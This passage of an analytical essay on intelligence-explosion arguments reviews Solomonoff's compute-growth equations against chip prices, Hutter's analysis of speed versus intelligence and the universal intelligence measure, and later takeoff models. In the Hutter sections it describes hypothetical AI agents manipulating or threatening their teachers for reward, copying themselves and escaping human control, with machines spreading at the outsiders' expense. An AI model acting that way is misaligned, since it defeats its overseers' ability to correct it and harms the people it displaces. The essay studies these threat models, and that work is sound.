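Bloom and colleagues have the stronger argument, but the exchange supports Solomonoff's case whichever side is right. All four adjustments lower $\beta$, and if research had not risen at all, $\beta$ would be zero, as he assumed.

Critics have also questioned what counts as an idea. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, rather than a fixed percentage, Guzey and colleagues calculate that research became about 64,000 times as productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that exponential growth should not be the default yardstick for chips that are already millions of times as dense as they were. These are good objections to the paper's title, but they don't affect Solomonoff's equation, which concerns percentage growth however ideas are defined. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and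 colleagues, 2026) found that firms now obtain more patents for a given amount of research. That gives Solomonoff's forecast little support, because his loop needs cheaper computers and more patents don't guarantee them.

### The price of computing since 1985

Solomonoff expected the price of computing to halve every four years, but it has fallen much faster. A Cray X-MP, a leading supercomputer of the mid-1980s, cost about $15 million and did at most about 0.8 billion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and does about 34 trillion a second at the same precision. The price of a calculation fell about 20 million times in less than 40 years, halving roughly every year and a half. At Solomonoff's rate it would have fallen less than a thousand times. This comparison uses peak speeds and leaves out the price of the computer the H100 runs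 in, but doubling the H100's price would lengthen the halving time by only about a month.

The pace has slowed. Since the mid-2000s, the number of calculations a dollar buys on graphics chips, which include the H100, has taken roughly two to two and a half years to double. Nintil, a science and technology blog, says Bloom and colleagues take the optimistic view that progress continues as usual. If a doubling takes two and a half years while research keeps growing at 6.8 per cent, $\beta$ is about 0.25, still well below the threshold.

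Solomonoff also badly underestimated the hardware needed to match a brain. At the Cray's price, his $10 million would have bought about half a billion calculations a second. A common estimate for the brain today is $10^{15}$, about two million times as many, though it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The parallel machines he favoured might have been cheaper than a Cray, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. In his afterthoughts he had allowed for an error of only a factor of 3 to 10.

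Solomonoff's price forecast was right, but mostly by luck, because the two mistakes almost cancel. He forecast that the computing power of one brain would cost $10,000 in 2025, which is about $30,000 after inflation. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ calculations a second at the low precision that neural networks use, so by the common estimate about $30,000 bought that much computing power in 2023.

Solomonoff's forecast was much less accurate on spending. It assumed $10 million a year, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware. Today's $300 billion is about $100 billion in 1985 dollars, which makes $R$ about 1,000 instead of 0.1. With that value, his equations would reach infinity two months after a machine could first do a computer scientist's job. Neither the price of hardware nor the budget is now an obstacle, but it is still uncertain whether machines can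 do the whole job and whether the physical world can keep up with them.

### Work that machines cannot speed up

Solomonoff's equations assume that enough machines can replace any number of people. If machines can instead speed up only 90 per cent of the work, and people have to do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many machines there are. The price of computing then halves every five months at best, so the infinity point disappears.

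In his middle case, the community would still reach a hundred times its original size, after about 13 years instead of 11. But it would do research only about nine times as fast, far short of a century of inventions in a single year, because the machines would spend most of their time waiting for people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that such a bottleneck can be temporary if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough. Its simulations of AI software research produce an explosion 49 per cent of the time.

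*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that research requires experiments and equipment as well as thinking, so adding more AI thinking to a fixed stock of laboratories becomes less and less useful. This also affects the lesson from chips, because the eighteenfold rise was in spending on people and equipment together, while Solomonoff's machines supply only the thinking. If fixed equipment lowers $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.2, there is still an infinity point, but it comes after 32 years instead of 15. If $\lambda$ falls below 0.2, there isn't one.

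The time each improvement takes is a stricter limit. In a differential equation, every improvement in computing takes effect at once, but engineers have to design, build and install a chip before it can help to design the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, however short, there can be no infinity point, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. For example, if each generation of chips takes at least a year, no more than eleven generations fit into eleven years, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while if each generation brought a larger percentage improvement than the last.

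Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. An AI can revise some of its own software in seconds, but replacing the current method of printing the finest features on chips could take decades. Fast loops like software revision improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless slow ones like chipmaking also advance.

Electricity would become too expensive for Solomonoff's budget well before its supply limited the technology. A community a hundred times the size of his original ten thousand scientists would need about a million brain-sized machines. A million H100s use about 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. Companies can supply that much, but the electricity would cost more than $300 million a year, about ten times his whole annual budget in today's money. Spending can therefore stay constant only if the machines' energy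 efficiency improves as fast as their price falls.

None of these limits rules out a very large acceleration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly if AI becomes a useful researcher before progress stops. That is plausible for ideas, given the low $\beta$ for chips, but less convincing for factories, which take time to build however many researchers there are.

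### The milestones in late 2026

Solomonoff's milestones did not arrive in the order he expected.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| B. General theory of problem solving | Not reached in the form he described |
| C. Useful work on self-improvement | Reached, with people still directing the research |
| D. Reading almost any English text | Reached by about 2023 |
| E. Human-level problem solving in chosen fields | Reached in programming and mathematics, but not in all of science |
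| F. Capacity of the computer science community | Reached in hardware, not in the work done |
| G. Many times that capacity | Not reached |

The milestone of reading English came first. Solomonoff had described three ways to get a machine to understand English: study grammar, program responses to commands, or let the machine learn as a child does, from very simple sentences to harder ones. He wanted to combine them but thought learning was essential, because a word's meaning varies too much with context for people to program every case. He was right about learning, and developers needed much less of the other two methods than he expected. They also trained networks on text of every level at once, rather than starting with simple sentences as he had proposed. It is less clear that current systems meet the whole milestone, because he wanted the machine to absorb what it read as a person does,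 and they do this mainly during training. Ord lists continual learning among the abilities they may still lack.

Self-improvement and human-level problem solving arrived close together, in the mid-2020s. Ord's examples of AI contributing to AI research include writing code for new AI systems and finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. This satisfies milestone C, which required only that a machine "could usefully work on" the problem of self-improvement. Solomonoff meant milestone E, human-level problem solving, to cover mathematics, science and industry. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but they can't yet run most laboratories. His preferred dates for the theory and the steps after it implied arrival in the early 2020s, so his forecast was only a few years early.

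Solomonoff was wrong to expect the general theory to be the bottleneck. He allowed that large collections of expert systems might achieve something "superficially like" milestone E without such a theory, but a general method of training worked instead, and developers improved it mostly by trial and error, much as Hall had expected. They still have to test a new system to find out what it can do, because no theory can predict it.

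Solomonoff's defenders can reply that his mathematics had already defined the goal and engineers lacked only the means to approximate it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes a kind of learning, which it traces to his 1985 work, that remained mostly an academic concern until large language models made it practical. If so, a missing theory was not what held back progress. Yet Solomonoff, who had published algorithmic probability in the 1960s, still thought in 1985 that the general theory might be 25 years away.

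Solomonoff also allowed about ten years between milestones E and F for copying the first human-level machine. There was no such delay, because training a large model takes so much hardware that its developers can run many thousands of copies as soon as it is finished. Companies already own millions of chips at least as fast as an H100, so by his measure of hardware they passed milestone F before milestone E. The copies do not yet amount to a second computer science community. They write much of the code and run many of the experiments, but people still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on how far such automation can speed up AI research as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

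## Hutter's 2012 analysis of what could explode

In Solomonoff's equations, computing gets cheaper and the number of researchers grows, but nobody has to become more intelligent. Hutter largely took an explosion in computing for granted and asked whether intelligence would explode with it. He was answering an article by Chalmers, who had avoided that question by not defining intelligence.

### "Solomonoff's law"

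Hutter thought the most compelling argument for a singularity was what he called "Solomonoff's law", though he gave it in the words of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AIs as capable as people take over, it doubles every two "subjective years of work", meaning two years as the AIs experience them. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast and do two years' work in one, so the second doubling takes a year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is

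$$T = 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

The terms after the first add up to half the series, so $T = 2 + T/2$, which gives $T = 4$ years for infinitely many doublings.

In *Sites* (1996), Yudkowsky announced the essay to a mailing list on 18 November. The wording Hutter quoted may be later, since a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000. But Yudkowsky had the argument in 1996, because he summarized it ten days after the announcement in an email, *Nanotechnology* (1996). The summary used doublings every 18 months, with infinity coming after three years, and he expected it in about 2025. In the same email he called his arguments "actually totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria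 can't think.

Solomonoff's own model adds researchers rather than speeding them up, and a machine keeps the capacity it had when someone bought it. In Yudkowsky's series, by contrast, every AI gets each new speed immediately and at no cost. If the first doubling takes four years, as Solomonoff assumed, the series adds up to eight years regardless of spending, while Solomonoff's equations give four and a half to 21 years for the budgets he considered. Still, Hutter had some reason to name the argument after Solomonoff. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, credits Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in connection with AI that improves itself.

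Hutter observed that if the argument is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, because progress would speed up rather than slow down as people usually expect. He did not expect a singularity in the strict sense, because physics probably limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. But computers were so far from that limit that he thought even approaching it would transform the world. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people would choose not to continue, though he did not consider that very likely.

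### An explosion that nobody notices

In Yudkowsky's series, computing speed explodes only when measured in the time of people outside. For the AIs, it still doubles every two years, as it did before they took over. After ten doublings, they have done 20 years of work and run 1,024 times as fast as at the start. Outside, all but a day and a half of the four years has passed. One second outside is now 17 minutes for the AIs, and their next two years will take 17 hours of outside time.

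Hutter based his analysis on this difference in viewpoint. He imagined a virtual world of software minds, perhaps initially scans of human brains. He called these minds insiders and the ordinary people watching them outsiders. If the insiders and everything around them sped up at the same rate, they would notice no change unless they could see the outside world. That world would appear to slow down and finally stop, and the people in it would seem slower but no less intelligent. Hutter compared this to a fall into a black hole, with the roles reversed. An astronaut falling in crosses the edge in a finite time by his own clock, but to a distant observer he seems to take forever.

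Outsiders could at first record what the insiders did and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later their equipment would be too slow to record it, and they could measure only coarse physical properties of the computers. The insiders might talk slowly to the outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Hutter suspected that the insiders' world would eventually look like random noise, because the insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

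The argument from compression establishes less than Hutter wanted. A compressed phone call sounds like noise to an eavesdropper but not to the person whose phone decodes it. Similarly, outsiders might be unable to overhear the insiders, but the insiders could still explain their results, as Solomonoff had hoped his machines would. Robin Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, doubted that understanding would end at any definite point. Foragers found farmers hard to understand, as farmers did industrial cities, and the difficulty grew as change sped up, but there was never a sharp boundary.

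If insiders feel nothing and outsiders see only noise, it is hard to say in what sense intelligence has exploded, so Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He thought that speeding up only the agent or only its world would make a difference. An agent in a faster world gets more information before each decision, while an agent that thinks faster than its world can think more about each observation. Both should improve decisions, though he suspected limits to how much a mind can do with more information or more time to think.

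The difference between speed and intelligence may matter less to people who have to live alongside such machines. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) discuss the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. A human mind at that speed would still be a human mind in kind, but it would be very hard to outwit because it would have so much more time to plan.

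Hutter also inferred that if AI had advanced mainly through faster hardware, and speed isn't intelligence, then human-level AI might be a long way off. He admitted that this involved "a lot of ifs", and progress over the next decade was evidence against it. Developers used faster hardware to train larger networks on more data, and the new networks could do things that the old ones couldn't have done at any speed. Hutter had allowed for this when he wrote that more computing leads to better decisions if the algorithm puts it to good use.

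### Where the computing goes

Whether anyone becomes more intelligent depends on what the insiders do with their computing power. The table gives Hutter's cases.

| Use of computing power | What insiders notice | Does intelligence explode? |
|---|---|---|
| The total stays fixed | Ordinary change in inventions, fashions and politics | Implausible |
| The whole virtual world runs faster | Nothing, except that the outside slows down | Not as far as they can tell |
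| The population grows, at the same speed | A larger and more inventive society | Not individually, perhaps collectively |
| Each individual can think more before acting | Better decisions | Perhaps, up to any limit on intelligence |

Hutter thought an explosion on fixed hardware implausible even if the insiders improved their algorithms, but he gave hardly any argument for this. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it is growing. If so, the first AIs that could fully automate AI development might produce much better ones within months, without new computers. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better algorithms have recently cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about two thirds each year. This is evidence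 against Hutter, but it isn't conclusive, because developers made those gains while their stock of hardware was also growing, and they used that hardware to test their ideas.

Adding individuals to a society does not make any of them cleverer. A larger society would invent more each year, and it might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result. By his classification, Solomonoff's 1985 equations describe a speed explosion, because they end with an unlimited number of computer scientists who may be no better than the first. Solomonoff's afterthought about one large, well-connected machine comes closer to an intelligence explosion.

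### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter also distinguished two ways of getting more computing power. In an inward explosion, insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until no better ones are physically possible. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers of the same quality. Both were happening in 2012, since people were building faster computers and more of them.

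An inward explosion only baffles outsiders, while an outward one takes their resources. Hutter expected that people, being less intelligent, would probably have to flee. The computers would soon spread too fast for people to escape, limited in theory only by the speed of light, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". He wrote this in the same even tone as the rest of the article, which is one reason people disagree about whether he was worried.

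Hanson thought the danger was overstated. Farmers quickly displaced foragers because farming needs land, but industry needs much less, and farming has continued beside it through many doublings of the industrial economy. If the machines' economy doesn't depend on land either, he saw no reason for it to displace older uses quickly. One commenter on *Hutter on Singularity* replied that machines would have a use for the Earth's surface, for electricity and cooling. Hanson's comparison is also much less reassuring when measured in years, because if the new economy doubled every month, 50 doublings would take just over four years.

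### A scale for intelligence

To say whether intelligence could explode, Hutter needed a definition of it. He used the one that he and Shane Legg had set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment answers with an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent's score, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

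$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, defined by how it acts after every possible history of observations and rewards.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
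- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest description of $\mu$ as a program for some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra digit in its description. Suppose a simple game takes 5 digits to describe and a complicated one takes 20. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in only the complicated game scores about 0.000001, while an agent that earns 0.5 in only the simple game scores 0.016, about 16,000 times as much. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess, has a very low $\Upsilon$.

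Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as the basis for a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter can correctly reply that some environments must count for more, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many, but this doesn't show that the simple ones should.

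The score ignores how long the agent takes and how much computation it uses, since the environment waits for each move. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their definition therefore includes Hutter's separation of speed from intelligence.

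AIXI gets the highest possible score. It begins with every environment a computer could simulate, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes how it learns by eliminating environments that conflict with what it has seen. It then works out the consequences of each action in the remaining environments and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI in full, so real machines can only approach the maximum. We can't measure exactly how close they are, because $K$ is not computable either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the major downside of the definition and proposes a practical substitute.

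### What an upper bound rules out

If no agent can beat AIXI, intelligence has a maximum, which seems to rule out an explosion. Hutter illustrated this with a world where the only activity is noughts and crosses. Nobody there can be more intelligent than a perfect player, however fast computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no computer we could build would finish the search. In a world of chess, players could keep improving forever without reaching the limit.

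He then showed how much depends on the choice of scale. If perfect chess has intelligence $I = 1$ and the best program at time $t$ has intelligence $I = t$, progress is steady and stops at 1. If the same programs are measured by $J = 1/(1 - I)$, their intelligence grows without bound as $t$ approaches 1.

| Time | Intelligence $I$ | Rescaled intelligence $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
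| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite value |

The new scale ranks the programs in the same order, and no program plays any differently. Yet $J$ follows $dJ/dt = J^2$, the equation of hyperbolic growth, and becomes infinite at time 1. Hutter didn't regard this as a real explosion. He found the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5.

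Rescaling can also make unbounded growth look bounded. If $c$ is the size of Solomonoff's community, $1 - 1/c$ never exceeds 1, even at the infinity point. But there is little reason to rescale the size of a research community, because it has a natural unit, the researcher. Intelligence has no such unit, and Everitt and colleagues note that growth that looks exponential on one scale can look linear on another.

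Sometimes the rescaled number is more useful. Suppose $I$ is the probability that an agent gets one step of a task right, and it must get all 1,000 steps right to succeed. At 0.99 the agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, at 0.999 it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.9999 it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Both improvements look negligible on the original scale, but together they turn an agent that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

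Hutter made a similar point about $\Upsilon$. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives, gains power or transforms the universe. He compared this to races that athletes win by a split second, and admitted that the analogy was weak. The long task is a better analogy because a small advantage there changes what the agent can accomplish as well as who comes first.

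The existence of a maximum is also not very informative, because it follows from how $\Upsilon$ is defined. $\Upsilon$ is a weighted sum of rewards that never exceed 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost completely on environments with descriptions of 100 digits or fewer, although nearly all environments are more complex. This may be overstated, because complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights add up. But each one has little effect on the score, so a machine could far surpass people at a complicated science and score almost no higher.

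Nobody knows where people stand on the scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in very simple environments but that only experiments could settle how well they would do in complex ones. Hutter doubted that people are near the top, though he couldn't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, not just faster, and he saw no good argument that the series ends with us. If people are far below the top, they might witness something like an intelligence explosion before it outran their understanding. If they are near the top, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. He thought much more intelligent machines were plausible but left it unclear whether the result would count as an "intelligence explosion".

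Part of the answer has since come from games. The best chess and Go programs now beat every human player, so people were well short of the limit in those narrow domains. By 2026 Hutter was more confident about the general case, and *From AGI to ASI* describes it as unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AIs.

### A society of AIXIs

Hutter expected competition in the virtual world. People might choose the first machines' goals, but "ultimately we will lose control", because those machines would build others. Machines with the goal of gaining more computing power would tend to get it and spread, and the others would die out. If competition also favoured intelligence, the population should eventually consist of agents as close to AIXI as their hardware allowed. Because AIXI is exactly defined, he hoped that mathematicians could study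 such a society before it existed.

Hutter guessed informally that an agent like AIXI would probably listen to its teachers, copy itself if copies served its goals, and improve itself. It would probably also manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He doubted that it would tamper with its own reward signal, as people do when they take drugs, because it would lose too much later reward by dying early, but he thought it might kill itself if its teachers had brought it up to believe in heaven. He did not settle whether such agents would be friendly or murderous. Everitt and colleagues later wrote that when two agents have conflicting goals, the one with the much higher $\Upsilon$ will typically get its way, so people are likely to lose out to machines whose goals differ from theirs.

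It is doubtful that competition would lead to AIXI. AIXI is the best agent on average over all environments, but competitors in one virtual world need to succeed only in that world. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that a more specialized algorithm can beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks, and Hutter remarked that bacteria are very good at surviving without being very intelligent. A society of AIXIs is also a problem for the theory, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate an AIXI. Agents that merely approximate AIXI avoid this problem, but the theorems about AIXI don't automatically apply to them.

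Hutter had stronger grounds for predicting a change that he expected much earlier. He thought society would value each life less once minds were software, because software is cheap to copy. Someone with a backup from yesterday would risk losing only a day of their life by doing something dangerous. He also expected governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free.

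### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging objection to $\Upsilon$ concerns the reference machine, the computer used to measure complexity. A description that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference is limited, because each machine can simulate the other using a fixed translation program. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an early version of their definition, Legg and Hutter therefore fixed one reference machine. In 2007 they conceded that changing the machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

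A bad choice of reference machine adds only a limited number of errors to Solomonoff's method of prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection. They constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight, say 99 per cent, to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. As long as the agent follows the routine, everything it sees fits this world as well as an ordinary one, so experience never lowers the 99 per cent. The expected value of departing is at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward, because there is only a 1 per cent chance that the agent is in a different world. If AIXI expects more than that from the routine, it never departs and so never learns whether the rewards would really stop.

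If the routine predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI does the same and loses to an agent that tosses a coin. An AIXI built on a rigged reference machine can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with an ordinary one. Conversely, any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, counts as almost perfectly intelligent under some reference machine. In 2012 Hutter called the definition objective and unbiased, but in 2015 he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also accepts that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

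The objection that nobody would choose such a machine depends on a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the one with the fewest internal states. One could also require short translations to and from a standard machine, but, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone then has to choose the standard. The requirement might not exclude much either. In the example with 99 per cent, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra digits to run any program written for the ordinary one. Translation the other way has to include a description of the routine, which is short if the routine is "do nothing".

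Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, so that it eventually discovers that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent, which comes to act well on average whichever reference machine it uses, but it has to try things it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Hutter's upper bound still holds, because each reference machine has its own AIXI with the highest score. His other conclusions are harder to defend. The distance between people and the top score is undefined until someone chooses a machine, and a society that converges on AIXI could converge on very different agents depending on that choice. *From AGI to ASI* does not use $\Upsilon$ literally. It needs only a wide gap between a system about as capable as a typical person and one that outperforms large groups of experts at nearly everything. Most people would recognize that gap without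 a formula, but an informal comparison can't provide the rigorous answers about superintelligent societies that Hutter had hoped for in 2012.

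## How later takeoff arguments differ

Whether intelligence explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and how soon. Good gave no figures for either, and Solomonoff gave figures only for the price of computing. Most later arguments about takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, are attempts to supply the missing figures.

The table lists the main arguments by date. The last row covers two papers from the research group Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, and Davidson and Tom Houlden wrote the sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

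| Author | What improves | What starts it | Why it would be fast | Main limit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machine design | One ultraintelligent machine | Better machines design better ones | None stated | A docile machine explains how |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Price of computing | Machines that match computer scientists | More machines do more research | New chip technologies may run out | Hardly discussed |
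| Vinge, 1993 | Minds of any kind | AI, networks, interfaces or biology | Smarter minds speed up progress | Hardware may level off | Confinement fails |
| Hanson, 1998 and 2008 | The whole economy | Software copies of human brains | Growth has jumped before | No project far outpaces the rest | Many owners compete |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2013 | An AI's own software and hardware | An AI that can reinvest its gains | High returns on reinvested thought | Returns may be too low | The AI's goals decide the outcome |
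| Chalmers, 2010 | Each new generation of AI | AI somewhat beyond people | Gains stay in proportion | Obstacles, or unwillingness to continue | Shape its values, test it in a virtual world |
| Hutter, 2012 | Computing, perhaps intelligence | Human-level software minds | Faster machines finish research sooner | Physics, and a maximum of intelligence | People eventually lose it |
| Bostrom, 2014 | One AI system | An AI that does most of the work on itself | Effort rises while difficulty stays low | Rising difficulty | People must solve it beforehand |
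| Forethought, 2025 | AI software on existing chips | AI that can do all AI research | Past returns to software research | Experiments, training time, limits of software | Safeguards before automation |

### What starts the process

Good's process begins with a machine that people have built. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) adds three other possible starting points. A large computer network might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination was superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge suspected that linking people with computers would be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a human mind.

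Several routes make superhuman intelligence more likely to arrive, but not all of them would lead to an explosion. A child with improved genes takes twenty years to grow up and start work on the next improvement, while a new program can start the day it is finished. By late 2026, AI had come by far the closest to superhuman intelligence. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right.

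Vinge also added unpredictability to the argument. He called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. He expected superhuman minds to bring the same kind of change that human minds had brought. Most animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, but people can imagine the result of an action before they try it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He meant better minds, not just faster ones, because he doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life would reach any human insight.

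The comparison with evolution supports one large jump in the pace of progress, but it gives little reason to expect a series of jumps at shorter and shorter intervals, which Vinge also thought likely. Unpredictability is also separate from speed, since people might be unable to predict what a superhuman mind would do even if it had taken a century to develop. And Vinge himself predicted a good deal about the world past the point where he thought prediction would fail, including that people would not control it.

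Later authors mostly lowered the starting point. Hanson began with emulations, software copies of scanned brains that need not be cleverer than the people scanned. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the turning point at a "crossover", after which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. Eth and Davidson require AI that can do everything AI researchers do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that progress can accelerate while people still do part of the research, provided that AI's contribution rises fast enough. It adds that full automation would not guarantee acceleration, and cites Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that it would.

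If a takeoff starts from less capable AI, many AIs together have to achieve some of what Good expected from a single superior machine. In the usual growth models they can, because enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a fair objection to relying on copies of a mediocre AI, but it is weaker if the AI being copied is as good as Radford.

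### How much each gain helps with the next

Chalmers supplied the premise that Good lacked, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that system can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains never shrink. The thesis doesn't determine how long each generation takes. Chalmers thought it conservative to allow decades for the step from human-level AI to something better, and decades more to reach something as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

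Chalmers clarified what Good's argument needs, but he gave little evidence for the thesis, which has to hold for every generation of machines. He observed that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also concerns design ability rather than general intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Turing's computers also couldn't design anything themselves.

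Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, left the size of the gains open and asked what would follow from different values. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942. Engineers describe a reactor by $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If $k$ is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. The Chicago reactor reached a $k$ of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought $k$ to 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

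Some of an AI's improvements can also take effect sooner than others. It could rewrite its own software or rent more computers almost at once, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion if the quick improvements alone could sustain the process. The AI would then need new factories only once it was already far more capable.

He compared this with two other possibilities. If returns are low, AI fizzles out, because even a million copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one once they have made the easy discoveries. If returns are slightly above the threshold, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

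Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. In 1962, Good had made a similar argument from the shortness of human evolution. Yudkowsky called his version "incredibly oversimplified", and it is hard to know what the pace of natural selection implies for engineers, who make improvements by other means. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem and did not estimate it.

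In a 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he had made the bolder argument that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out or explode, because steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Exponential growth does require an exact balance in the equations. But a process slightly above or below that balance can look exponential for a long time, and many recent estimates are close to that balance.

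Bostrom reduced the matter to a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort to improve it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. In his best-known example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

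These figures follow from three assumptions. The developers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. At the crossover, where $I$ is 1, the system contributes as much effort as they do, and its contribution then rises in proportion to $I$. Recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so each further unit becomes easier. The equation is then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,(1 + I)\,I, \qquad a = \frac{\ln 2}{18} \text{ per month}$$

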